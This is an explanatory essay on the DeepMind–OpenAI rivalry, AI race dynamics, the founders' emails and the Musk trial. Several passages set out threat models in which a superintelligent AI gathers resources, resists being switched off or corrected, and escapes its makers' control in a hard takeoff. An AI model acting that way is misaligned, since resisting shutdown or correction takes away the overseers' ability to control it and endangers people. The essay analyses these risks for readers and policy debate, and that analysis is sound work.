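# The race between Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the argument that it doesn't matter who wins "if everyone dies"

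## DeepMind, OpenAI and the fear of an AI race

Google DeepMind and OpenAI are two of the companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. DeepMind started in London in 2010 and has belonged to Google since 2014. OpenAI followed in California in 2015, largely because its founders feared that Google would otherwise build AGI first. People who worry about AI have disagreed ever since about whether adding a competitor made anyone safer. In January 2018 one of OpenAI's founders, Greg Brockman, wrote to another, Elon Musk: "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." In the same email, Brockman asked for a major expansion so that OpenAI could compete.

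### AGI, alignment and the fear of extinction

In 2015 AGI was still a distant idea. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) called the abilities of existing systems "impressive but narrow", as a program that could label photographs could do little else. The founders expected researchers to keep reducing such limits until, in the extreme case, machines reached human performance "on virtually every intellectual task", but they said it was hard to predict when.

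Alignment is the work of making an AI pursue what its makers intend, so that they can control what it does. Ordinary software hardly needs a word for this, because a programmer writes each step. In deep learning, the technique behind most of the recent progress in AI, engineers instead design a network, feed it data and let an automatic procedure adjust it until it performs well on that data. They have to find out afterwards how it behaves in situations unlike its training, which could be dangerous with a system much cleverer than they are.

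Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom did the most to turn that unease into an argument about extinction. Yudkowsky, a self-taught decision theorist, founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000. According to TIME (2023), he has warned for more than two decades that powerful AI could, and probably will, kill all of humanity. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, made the case most fully in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, whose title is his term for an AI far beyond human ability.

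The argument starts from the claim that ability and aims are separate. A machine can be extremely good at reaching whatever goals it has, and being clever does not by itself make it care about people. Almost any goal is also easier to reach with more money, more computers and nobody able to switch the machine off, so a capable system with a harmless-sounding task would have a reason to gather resources and resist interference. Bostrom's stock example is an AI given the task of making paperclips, which without any malice ends up turning everything within reach, including people, into paperclips or the means of making them. Finally, an AI as good as people at AI research might improve its own design, and the improved version might do so again, faster. The result would be a hard takeoff, a very fast jump from weak AI to AI far beyond human ability, and the makers might not get a second attempt.

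This was a minority view among AI researchers before 2015, and it depends heavily on its last step. If AI improves slowly, engineers can find and fix faults in weak systems before they build strong ones. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, wrote in comments published in the 2015 reading-group post *Superintelligence 28* that many of Bostrom's proposals assume progress near the end will come easily, which he said may be true but is not obvious. A highly secretive international project, for instance, makes less sense if building AGI is slow and difficult.

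### Two different dangers

OpenAI's founders wrote in 2015 that human-level AI could do enormous damage "if built or used incorrectly". Building it incorrectly and using it incorrectly are different dangers, and much of the confusion in the dispute comes from treating them as one.

The two dangers are that nobody controls AGI and that the wrong people do. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom calls these the "control problem", which is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend, and the "political problem", which is how to get the people or institutions who hold such power to use it for the common good. In the *OpenAI Email Archives*, a collection of their messages drawn mostly from court filings, OpenAI's founders call the worst political outcome an "AGI dictatorship", in which one person or company controls the world through AGI.

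A would-be dictator needs an AGI that obeys. If nobody has worked out how to make one obey, no company can benefit itself or anyone else by building AGI first, whatever its intentions. So the political danger exists only to the extent that somebody solves the control problem, at least well enough to make an AGI do what they want.

The remedies also differ, and they conflict. The natural remedy for a dictatorship is to give more people access to the technology. Bostrom quotes Musk's reason for backing OpenAI, that if everyone has AI powers then no small set of people can have "AI superpower". The natural remedy for loss of control is more time, which a developer with close rivals lacks. Bostrom supposes that a safety mechanism takes six months to design, install and test after the rest of the AI works. A developer with a two-year lead can take the six months, but one whose rivals are a few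 weeks behind would lose the lead by doing so, possibly to somebody less careful. A safety method that makes the AI run a hundred times slower creates the same problem.

Bostrom was writing about openness, the practice of publishing code and research. But his reasoning also applies to anything else that narrows the gap between competitors, and a well-funded new lab can do that. Whether OpenAI narrowed the gap depends on how far ahead DeepMind was and on what OpenAI published.

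### The two labs and their founders

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in November 2010. Hassabis, a former chess prodigy with a doctorate in neuroscience, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on predicting the shapes of proteins. In 2023 Google merged the lab with its other main AI research group to form Google DeepMind. Hassabis led it until August 2026, when he stepped down in a restructuring that followed model delays and a string of departures (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). He is now its chair and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu runs the lab, according to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026).

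OpenAI's founders announced it on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit research company. Its backers had committed $1 billion, but it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that over the next few years. Its co-chairs were Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Musk, who runs the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, was an early funder who later left, founded a competing lab called xAI and sued OpenAI. Altman was then president of Y Combinator, a firm that funds and trains start-ups, and is now OpenAI's chief executive. Greg Brockman, previously chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, took the same post at OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, a leading machine-learning researcher from Google, became research director.

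Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* recounts that the founders presented the new lab as an alternative to DeepMind because they feared that a single technology giant would monopolise the most powerful AI. (The trial, over Musk's claim that OpenAI had abandoned its non-profit mission, ended in May 2026 when the jury found that he had sued too late.) The founders' remedy in 2015 was to spread AI as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely", according to the copy of the announcement in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), posted the same day for the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with AI risk. The version now on OpenAI's own site reads "as possible", without "safely".

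### What makes a contest a race

Suppose two newspapers hold the same rumour about a government minister, and whichever prints it first will get nearly all the readers. Either editor could find out whether the rumour is true by spending an hour on the phone with a second source, but the other paper may print it within that hour. So both editors print it without checking, although each would have preferred to check and would certainly have done so if theirs were the only paper in town.

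In an AI race, too, each developer gains by being first and can move faster by taking less care. Both conditions matter. Two bakeries on one street compete, but neither has much reason to skip the fire inspection to open a day early, because the second to open still sells bread. The AI race differs from the newspapers' race in who a mistake can harm. A false story hurts the minister and then the paper, but a misaligned AGI could kill people who had no part in the race and never agreed to the risk.

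People often say "arms race" instead, but in an arms race each side wants to stay stronger than the other in case of a fight. A commenter in the online discussion *AI arms race* passed on the suggestion that developing superintelligence is better described as "a plain old race", where the point is to get there first. A lead matters more in this kind of race, because a developer slightly behind at the moment of a hard takeoff may never get the chance to catch up, as a country slightly behind in tanks could the next year.

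### Bostrom's account of race dynamics

Bostrom discussed AI races over several pages of *Superintelligence*, a year before OpenAI existed. He wrote that a race dynamic exists when one project fears being overtaken by another, even if there is no second project. His example is the atomic bomb, which the Allies would probably have built more slowly if they had not wrongly believed that Germany might be close to one.

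Bostrom argues, from a simple mathematical model he built with two colleagues, that the damage a race does to safety depends partly on how close the competitors are, how many there are and how far they share the same aims. The worst case is a race between equally able teams. Only their precautions separate them, so the team that takes the fewest wins. One team, afraid of falling behind, takes a little more risk, the others match it, and this repeats until nobody takes any care. When one team is far more able than the rest, the pressure eases because a small extra risk no longer changes who comes first. More teams increase the danger, since each has less chance of winning and so less reason to hold back. The danger falls if each team has a stake in the others' success, because each then has less to lose by being beaten.

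He thought a race between states might end in an attack on the leading project, or in the leader striking first. He expected a race between companies to cause less direct destruction but to have an outcome almost as bad, because most of the expected harm comes from reduced precaution rather than fighting. He recommended collaborating early, while nobody yet knows who stands to gain most from working alone. He also proposed a "common good principle", under which people would develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. OpenAI's stated purpose in 2015 is very close to the first half of that principle, but founding another lab is harder to reconcile with his advice to have fewer competitors.

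In the book, Bostrom also addressed the argument that trying to steer technology is futile because somebody will build whatever can be built. He granted something close to this for the sake of argument, but held that it would still matter when a technology arrives, who builds it and in what circumstances. He saw strong reasons to think that superintelligence would be safer if it arrived later, mainly because work on controlling it had barely begun. He also saw drawbacks to delay, since superintelligence might protect humanity from other catastrophes, and people alive now have a selfish reason to want it soon because they will otherwise die within a century or so.

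Brundage doubted that the simple model fitted the real industry. He argued that safety and speed may not trade off so neatly, because customers may prefer careful firms, many researchers care about safety for its own sake, and an AI that has to work closely with people may need to be safe to be useful at all. *Superintelligence 28* also corrects the logic. Winning is worth little to a team whose unsafe AI then ruins the world, so a team will often accept a lower chance of winning in return for a better outcome if it wins. A race should therefore usually reduce safety below the level everyone would like, and eliminate it only in special cases. This conclusion is weaker than the race to zero, but still alarming because extinction is among the possible outcomes.

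### Chronology, 2010 to 2018

- **November 2010:** Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman founded DeepMind.
- **2014:** Google bought DeepMind. Bostrom published *Superintelligence*.
- **25 May 2015:** Altman emailed Musk to suggest an AI project that would get there before Google.
- **11 December 2015:** OpenAI's founders announced it to the public.
- **March 2016:** DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go.
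- **Early 2017:** OpenAI's leaders realised that computing power for AGI would cost billions of dollars, by OpenAI's own timeline.
- **September 2017:** Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that he might end up a dictator, and told Altman that they did not fully trust his judgement, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016*.
- **January 2018:** Brockman sent Musk the email about winning and dying.
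- **February 2018:** Musk left OpenAI's board.
- **April 2018:** OpenAI published a charter in which it promised to stop competing with, and start helping, a careful project that came close to AGI first.
- **26 December 2018:** Musk put the probability of OpenAI being relevant at 0% and wrote that humanity's future was, unfortunately, in Hassabis's hands, in an email that The Tech Emails Files reproduces from the court exhibits.

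As of December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, a lab that former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, lead the field, with Google close behind. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), a test report of 18 November, ranked Google's newest model third, after OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis (2026) had ranked five models from OpenAI and Anthropic above Google's best.

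## Why the founders wanted a rival to Google

Sam Altman proposed a new AI lab to Elon Musk in an email on 25 May 2015. He thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", after the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Altman thought the project could hire many of the fifty or so best researchers. They would earn start-up-like rewards if it worked, and a non-profit would hold the technology on the world's behalf. Musk replied two hours later that the idea was probably worth a conversation, according to the court documents in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

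Altman's email already contains most of the reasoning behind OpenAI. He started from the inevitability argument, the claim that somebody will build AGI anyway, so the only choice is who builds it. He then assumed that Google would be a bad choice and that a new lab would improve matters. He did not argue for any of these claims, and a person could easily accept one while rejecting the others.

### A lab for "individual empowerment"

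On 24 June Altman sent Musk a plan. The new lab would try to build general AI before anyone else and use it for "individual empowerment", which he thought was the safest version of the future. Seven to ten people would start work in a spare building in Mountain View, the Californian town where Google has its headquarters.

The founders hoped that if AI extended the will of many separate people, nobody could use it to dominate the rest. The *OpenAI Email Archives* include answers that Brockman drafted for a magazine's fact checker in March 2016. He wrote that many agents with about the same capabilities could keep any one bad actor in check. Musk approved the wording, and a month later he wrote that they had created OpenAI because no one company or person should control AI.

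The governance Altman proposed in June 2015 was much narrower. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Five people would decide what that meant when it was not obvious: Musk, Altman, Bill Gates of Microsoft, Pierre Omidyar of eBay and Dustin Moskovitz of Facebook. Musk replied, "Agree on all". By November the proposed board had shrunk to Musk, Altman and Sutskever, who would elect two outsiders. Nothing in the plan made the decision-makers accountable to the humanity they would decide for, although five people are better than one and any organisation needs somebody in charge.

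### Musk's quarrel with Larry Page

Altman did not say in either email what was wrong with Google. Musk has given his own reason many times, most recently at the trial in April 2026. He testified that he had asked Larry Page, Google's co-founder, what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. According to Musk, Page answered that this would be fine as long as the AI survived. When Musk said that was insane, Page called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than AI. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* quotes him telling the court that this insult is the reason OpenAI exists.

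The quarrel between Musk and Larry Page went back at least to Musk's 2013 birthday party, which Walter Isaacson describes in his biography of Musk. According to Business Insider's summary of the book, Page said that the distinction between humans and machines was unimportant and that machines might be the next phase of evolution. Musk then approached Hassabis, who was considering selling DeepMind to Google, and told him that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry". Musk and Luke Nosek, a co-founder of PayPal, also tried to raise the money to buy DeepMind themselves. Their offer never reached DeepMind's board, and Google announced its purchase of the company in 2014.

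Most of this account comes from Musk or from a biographer who interviewed him, and it is less tidy than Musk's courtroom version. In 2014, Page still admired Musk enough to say he would rather give his money to Musk than leave it to charity (Fortune, 2023). According to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*, Musk said in pre-trial testimony that the friendship ended because he recruited Sutskever from Google for OpenAI. The remark about speciesism may well explain why Musk feared Google, but the final break with Page came only once they were competing for staff.

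If Musk reported the remark accurately, it points to a danger other than dictatorship. Someone who does not mind machines replacing people has little reason to spend time keeping the machines under control, so the disaster to expect from Page would be that everyone dies. The bid for DeepMind does not fit a fear of concentrated power very well either. If it had succeeded, DeepMind would have kept its lead, and Musk would have been one of its owners.

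### "One mind to rule the world"

By early 2016 Musk was worried about DeepMind. On 19 February he wrote to his colleagues that the probability of DeepMind "creating a deep mind", by which he evidently meant AGI, rose every year. He thought it would probably pass 10% within two or three years, though it might not pass 50%. He added that he had found it far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. Three days later, while approving higher pay for recruits, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if they won, "with their one mind to rule the world philosophy".

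Sutskever, who knew the research better, was calmer. He replied to the first email the same morning, saying that nobody could build AI yet because the field lacked key ideas, and he named several unsolved problems, including language. DeepMind did not build AGI in the next three years, although that hardly refutes an estimate above 10%. The habit of overestimating competitors is more doubtful. It leads a car maker to spend too much on engineering, but it may lead an AI lab to take real risks to beat a competitor that is far from building AGI. Bostrom's example of the Allies and the German bomb shows how easily that can happen.

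Musk was also alarmed by Hassabis personally. Brockman testified in May 2026 that Musk talked about Hassabis "many, many times" and was "fixated" on him. The first thing Brockman remembered Musk asking at a dinner about AI was whether Hassabis was evil. Digitpatrox's *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head* quotes an email in which Musk described a dinner with Hassabis before OpenAI's founding as "extremely alarming".

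He did not explain what he meant by a "one mind" philosophy. One possible explanation is that Hassabis planned to reach AGI first and then use the lead to make it safe, as Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher but not a founder, said in 2025. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google*, OpenAI's founders did not trust Hassabis with that much power and wanted a "countervailing force". The emails confirm the distrust, but Kokotajlo's knowledge of the plan appears to be second-hand.

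If he is right about it, "one mind to rule the world" was an unfriendly name for a plan with considerable merit. Bostrom pointed out that a long lead gives the leader more time for safety work. Whether the plan sounds prudent or sinister depends on how much one trusts the leader. Readers who commented under the email archive disagreed about this. One thought a single AGI in responsible hands was humanity's best chance, and could not see how making more AGIs would address a fear of AGI. Another found the founders' position natural for people who wanted many different users to have access and did not think a single all-powerful AI was inevitable.

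A *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, describes Hassabis as a man who sees himself as a pure scientist but also identifies strongly with Ender Wiggin, the boy commander in the novel *Ender's Game* who has to save humanity from an alien species. This is evidence of great ambition, but the people who feared him were also very ambitious.

### Hassabis's reply

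Hassabis wrote to Musk on 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch. The email archive blacks out the sender's name, but Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) prints it. Hassabis wrote that giving AI away would not "somehow magically solve the safety problem", that OpenAI's approach might increase the risk to the world, and that he would like to hear the counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders. Sutskever responded that OpenAI could share less of its science as AGI came nearer, and Musk replied "Yup". The published thread contains no answer to Hassabis.

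Hassabis was objecting to OpenAI's method, and he did not say in the email why anybody should trust him or Google with AGI. The pledge he obtained from Google when he sold DeepMind is more informative. Under it, nobody would use DeepMind's AI for military or weapons purposes, according to TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*. So he cared how his employer might use the technology and tried to restrict it in advance. Google has since dropped the pledge and now sells its services, including DeepMind's AI, to the armed forces of the United States and Israel, among others.

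This makes Hassabis look less like a future dictator and Google look more worrying. TIME observes that AGI requires computing power that only a few giants have, which gives Google leverage over him. When Hassabis gave up running DeepMind in August 2026, Google's chief executive announced the change and named a successor who would report to the chief executive, according to Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. An employee in that position could hardly rule the world without first escaping his employer's control, but someone who feared an AGI dictatorship could reasonably reply that the employer had always been the problem.

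### Whether anyone could have stopped AI

Altman wrote that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI. The weaker claim that Altman himself could not stop it is much easier to defend. If he and Musk had done nothing in 2015, Google and Facebook would have kept developing AI. But that is little evidence about what many developers and governments could have done together. Countries have saved fisheries by agreeing on quotas, even though no single boat could have saved one by staying in port. AI may be harder to restrain than fishing, and Altman may have been right that no agreement would hold, but he gave no argument for this in the email.

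He did favor regulation. In the same message he promised that the project would "aggressively support all regulation", and in June he told Musk he had in mind a public letter on the subject. He proposed to release it only after the lab was under way, when he could present it as the thoughts of someone already building AI.

Even if AGI was inevitable, people could still choose when and under what circumstances to build it, as well as who would build it. The timing would still matter, just as most people care when they die even though death is inevitable. Bostrom had argued that both the timing and the circumstances of AGI were important.

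The inevitability argument is also in tension with the plan Altman built on it. He thought a project with many of the best fifty researchers could beat Google to AGI. Sutskever likewise believed that progress depended on powerful ideas, which "top people" produce. If a few dozen people matter that much, what they work on and how hard somebody pushes them should affect when AGI arrives. Altman could answer that most of them were already working on AI, so hiring them would change who benefited but not when AGI arrived. That would be true only if the new lab brought in no extra money and did not make anyone at Google hurry.

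The prediction that others will build AGI anyway is also partly self-fulfilling. Founders who start a lab because they believe it add another competitor, which gives the next worried founders more reason to start their own.

In February 2018 Shivon Zilis, an OpenAI adviser who was close to Musk, wrote to him that a good future was very unlikely "if someone doesn't slow Demis [Hassabis] down". She thought Musk had more influence over Hassabis than he realised. Musk doubted he could do it "in a meaningful way", as PC Gamer reports from the trial documents, and neither of them suggested slowing OpenAI down too.

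Years later, a reader of the email archive gave a better defence of the founders than Altman had. Another reader had argued that someone can accept that AI will come and still refuse to hasten it. The first replied that if the founders had held back, AGI might have arrived five years later, with more idle hardware available for a sudden jump and in the hands of people who did not care about humanity's long-term future, which was not obviously better. This argument is stronger than Altman's because it compares two outcomes, whereas he had declared one of them impossible. But it works only if the people at Google cared less about that future than the founders did.

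### Whether Google was worse

Musk told the jury that in 2015 Google had all the money, all the computers and all the talent (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He was exaggerating, but Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also testified that Google was by far the dominant player in machine learning at the time. This made Google the company most likely to build AGI first, but it did not show that Google would handle AGI worse than anyone else, and the founders' alternative was still only a plan.

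The founders' best reason for thinking their plan was better was that a non-profit has no shareholders to satisfy, and so has one less reason to hurry. In 2015 they told themselves that they would build AI more safely than profit-driven companies like Google and Facebook could. This advantage lasted only as long as OpenAI didn't need investors. In 2026 Musk argued in court that humanity could stop AI from "killing us all" only by keeping it from profit-seekers, and later acknowledged that his own xAI is a for-profit company, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Brockman acknowledged at the same trial that his stake in OpenAI's for-profit arm might be worth more than $20 billion.

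The companies' recent dealings with the Pentagon also make it hard to single out Google. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) reports that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, which wanted to keep its AI out of mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Rivals then accepted the terms Anthropic had rejected, and Google has reached an agreement that allows any lawful government use of its Gemini models. The founders could not have known this in 2015, but it suggests that they put too much weight on a lab not being Google.

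At the time, the founders were relying on Musk's report of a private conversation and a general distrust of corporate power. I think that was enough to justify worry, but it was weak support for starting a competitor. One reader of the emails suspected that, without the story about Page, the founders would have found some other fault with whoever was ahead, because ambitious people tend to believe they can do the most important job better than anyone else. Another thought that one more careful conversation between Musk and Page might have prevented the rivalry. Neither guess can be checked, though Musk's readiness to buy DeepMind fits the first fairly well.

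### A second candidate for absolute power

Whether another lab spreads power depends on how AGI arrives. In a hard takeoff, the first lab to build AGI might gain so much power that the number of competing labs would no longer matter. A rival would only change the odds of which lab got there first. Suppose that Google, left alone, had a 20% chance of turning AGI into a dictatorship, and that a new lab takes half of Google's chances of being first. If the new lab would have a 10% chance of creating a dictatorship if it won, the overall risk falls from 20% to 15%. If the new lab is no more trustworthy than Google, the risk stays at 20%. In both cases, the competition may have made it more likely that nobody controls the AGI, and an increase of more than five percentage points in that risk would outweigh even the gain from the better lab.

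If AI improves gradually, several labs may reach similar abilities and restrain one another, as Brockman hoped. But then Google getting there first is also much less frightening, because others can catch up. So the founders' remedy makes most sense without the hard takeoff that would best justify their fear. A rival would help most in an intermediate case, where a lead turns into permanent power slowly enough for a close second to prevent it. But the second lab would have to stay close throughout, and Bostrom thought evenly matched races were the worst for safety.

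OpenAI's founders came to see the problem in 2017, while negotiating over a for-profit company that Musk wanted to control. In August, Zilis relayed Brockman and Sutskever's conditions to Musk. They could accept Musk having near-total control at first, but wanted an "ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI if they created it. Musk called this "very annoying". In September he proposed a board on which he would "unequivocally have initial control", with his influence falling to a quarter as the board grew to sixteen members.

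On 20 September Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts", which he and Brockman had signed. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an AGI dictatorship, and that they shared Musk's concern that Hassabis could create one. They therefore thought it unwise to set up a company that would let Musk himself "become a dictator" if he wanted to. Musk had said that he did not want to control the final AGI. They replied that the negotiation had shown how much absolute control mattered to him, since he insisted on being chief executive while saying that he hated the job. He might well choose to keep his power when the time came, they wrote. Musk had also told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, because once the company was on track to AGI, it would matter far more than any individual who left.

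They admitted noticing all this late. Thinking seriously about success had seemed arrogant, and the prospect of a financial return had kept them from pressing the point about control.

Brockman and Sutskever objected to an arrangement in which everyone else would depend on Musk remaining a good man, so their argument holds even if he was one. The objection applies equally to Google, and it is better than asking whether Hassabis was evil. It also undermines the original case for OpenAI, because if nobody should hold such power alone, replacing Google's leaders with nicer people is not enough. Musk could fairly have replied that his plan would dilute his control, and he had written that if everyone else on the board was truly against them, "we should probably lose". But Brockman and Sutskever worried that he would change his mind before the dilution happened.

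Musk replied nine minutes later that this was "the final straw". Brockman and Sutskever could leave or continue with OpenAI as a non-profit, he wrote, and he would stop funding it until they had firmly committed to stay. In May 2026 Altman testified that Musk had wanted to seize control of OpenAI, according to *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company* (Hairsine, 2026). But Brockman and Sutskever had doubts about Altman as well. They had written that they did not understand why the chief executive title mattered so much to him, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. Altman replied the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit structure. In March 2019 he became chief executive of OpenAI's new for-profit company.

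## Whether OpenAI's launch made the race worse

Within days of the launch, critics argued that OpenAI would help careless people build dangerous AI by publishing its work, as its founders had promised to do. Critics later made the broader argument that starting a second lab had broken up a group of people who might have built AGI together, or at least without hurrying. OpenAI could address the first criticism by keeping its work secret, as it has largely done, but it could hardly address an objection to its existence.

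### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

In *Should AI Be Open?*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2015) responded to an interview that Musk and Altman gave to the journalist Steven Levy. Altman told Levy that "anything the group develops will be available to everyone". Levy asked whether that would help a "Dr. Evil" who wanted to misuse it. Altman answered that most people are good and that many AIs would together contain the occasional bad actor. He was more afraid that a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else would go wrong or fall into Dr. Evil's hands.

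Alexander thought they were worrying about the wrong threat, because Dr. Evil could only use a superintelligence that obeyed him, and nobody knew how to build one. If he managed to build one, Alexander wrote, the right response would be to "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because humanity would have got much further with the control problem than it could reasonably have expected.

Alexander proposed thinking instead about a race between Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity and will keep testing until confident that the design is safe. Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about that and wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral wins any fair contest, since skipping the tests may save years. Alexander had hoped the contest would be unfair, because the smartest researchers would see what was at stake and join Dr. Good.

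Publishing destroys that hope. Suppose Dr. Good's team works out how to build a superintelligence and decides to test the design before switching it on. If the team has put its research on the internet, Dr. Amoral can download the design and switch it on at once. The talent on Dr. Good's side then gives the team no time for testing. The speed of the whole field depends on the most careless person who can use the research.

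Alexander illustrated this with an invented history of the atomic bomb. Rich and clever people in the 1920s worry that one country will corner the world's uranium and rule everyone else. They pay physicists to invent a bomb that anyone can make from the parts of a Model T car, but a small mistake in building it blows up half the planet. They post the instructions to every household so that nobody can monopolise the weapon, and within a week the world is destroyed.

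### When publishing is dangerous

The story depends on the bomb being both extremely powerful and very easy to get wrong. Alexander's argument about AI depends on the same two assumptions, as he acknowledged. If AI improves slowly and is easy to control, publishing stops any single owner from gaining too much power. The danger comes from a hard takeoff combined with a difficult control problem.

One of his reasons to expect a hard takeoff was that evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get from spears to nuclear weapons. He inferred that most of the differences in intelligence that matter lie within a narrow band, and that an AI as clever as a cow might need only more hardware to pass straight through it. There would then be little time when many people owned useful AIs and could use them to restrain one another.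 The evolutionary evidence is weaker than it looks, because human brains changed little between the invention of spears and that of nuclear weapons. Over that time people accumulated knowledge, which is slower than adding hardware to a computer.

Alexander illustrated the control problem with Google Maps. Excellent engineers had worked on it for years and tens of millions of people used it daily, yet it still occasionally directed a driver towards the edge of a canyon. Google can correct such a fault after someone notices it, but an AI more powerful than its makers might resist correction, so they would have to find the fault beforehand. If the AI advanced quickly from cow-level intelligence to far beyond human intelligence, tests at the earlier stage would be poor evidence of how it would behave later, because it would have new options.

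The argument changes if one of the two assumptions fails. If the takeoff is sudden but the AI reliably obeys whoever runs it, Dr. Evil becomes a real worry, and Alexander pointed out that this is a reason not to give him the research. If progress is slow but control is difficult, publishing might even help, because thousands of outsiders could look for faults while the systems were still too weak to do much damage. Alexander said little about this second case, but the years since 2015 have so far looked more like it. AI has improved over a decade rather than in a month, and the methods for controlling it remain imperfect. A sudden takeoff may still be ahead, because the usual argument for one depends on AI that can do AI research.

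Alexander also doubted that openness would do much good even if AI progress were slow and manageable. He noted that people had once feared Microsoft would use Windows to become an all-powerful monopoly, but Apple and Google then outcompeted it. If a company became too strong, the government could break it up, unless the company had an AI that could defeat the American military before the government noticed, which would imply a hard takeoff. He preferred constitutional government to rule by Larry Page, but he considered the danger of Google secretly taking over the world much less serious than extinction.

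This is the weakest part of the essay, because Microsoft's customers could leave, whereas the founders feared a dictatorship that nobody could escape or outlast. But Alexander needed only to claim that extinction is much worse than Google being in charge, which most people would probably accept. The founders had to show that a dictatorship was so much more likely than extinction that it deserved priority, and they never tried to.

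The essay also omits what Dr. Amoral would need besides the research. A published method is useless to someone who can't pay for the computers, and training a leading AI now costs far more than any careless individual has. So when research is published, the most careless of the few organisations that can afford to use it sets the pace. Releasing the trained model is riskier, because running an AI takes much less hardware than training it.

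Yudkowsky later described a danger that would remain even after Dr. Good succeeded. He expected any workable method of control to involve careful limits that kept a powerful AI from applying all of its ability to a task. Anyone with a copy of the AI could remove those limits, he said on the podcast Bankless in 2023, according to the *Full Transcript*. If he is right, publishing the AI would be unsafe even if the solution to the control problem were published with it.

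### The answer to Hassabis

When Hassabis wrote to Musk on 2 January 2016 to complain about the new lab's enthusiasm for open source, he linked to Alexander's essay. He said it expressed "some of the more obvious points" well, but that there were other important considerations, which he did not list. Musk forwarded the message within minutes and, according to the timestamps in the *OpenAI Email Archives*, settled the matter with Sutskever within an hour of receiving it.

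Sutskever summarised the essay accurately and did not dispute it. He wrote that if there is a hard takeoff and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with an "overwhelming amount of hardware" to build an unsafe one. As they got closer to building AI, he argued, it would therefore "make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still considered sharing everything the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk sent a one-word reply agreeing, according to the trial exhibit reproduced by Internal Tech Emails.

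The founders had publicly defended openness as a protection against concentrated power. But when Sutskever responded privately to an argument that openness might kill everyone, he defended it as a way to hire people. He may have believed in both reasons, and a lab without good researchers would not have protected anyone. Still, recruitment benefits OpenAI, while everyone bears the risk Hassabis described.

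The plan to withhold some technology predated Sutskever's email. On 20 November 2015 Altman told Musk that the new lab's bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, and that the researchers' contracts would refer to this rule. His promise to Levy that everyone would get everything therefore went further than his own proposal. Brockman was more careful in March 2016, when he told a magazine's fact checker that it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. OpenAI published Sutskever's email years later, during the dispute with Musk, to show that Musk had understood all along that the mission did not require open-sourcing AGI.

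Sutskever's remedy works if AGI arrives gradually, because OpenAI could publish harmless early work, watch for signs of danger and stop publishing in time. It works badly in a hard takeoff, the scenario he was answering, because there may be no clear warning and the essential ideas may already have been published. It also weakens the original case against Google, because people would have to trust a secretive OpenAI to share the benefits much as they would have to trust a secretive Google that made the same promise.

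Google had a commercial interest in the argument too. According to Digitpatrox, its policy staff asked to speak to Brockman a few months later because they feared OpenAI would persuade the public that nobody should keep an AI's code secret. This helps to explain why the people at OpenAI might have discounted what Hassabis said, though it doesn't make him wrong about safety.

OpenAI did become less open. In 2020 it published a research paper describing GPT-3, a program that writes text, but did not release the model. By then it had published a good deal, and in an online discussion in 2021 one critic singled out its work on scaling laws, which let a developer predict how much a model will improve with more data and computing power. The critic thought that this work and the success of OpenAI's text models had shown other companies where the profits were and brought them into the race. Neither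 Alexander's essay nor Altman's proposed bylaw quite covers this case. Other companies did not have to copy a dangerous AI to join the race, and a graph of how well small models perform is not dangerous by itself, so a rule against releasing dangerous technology would probably have allowed OpenAI to publish it.

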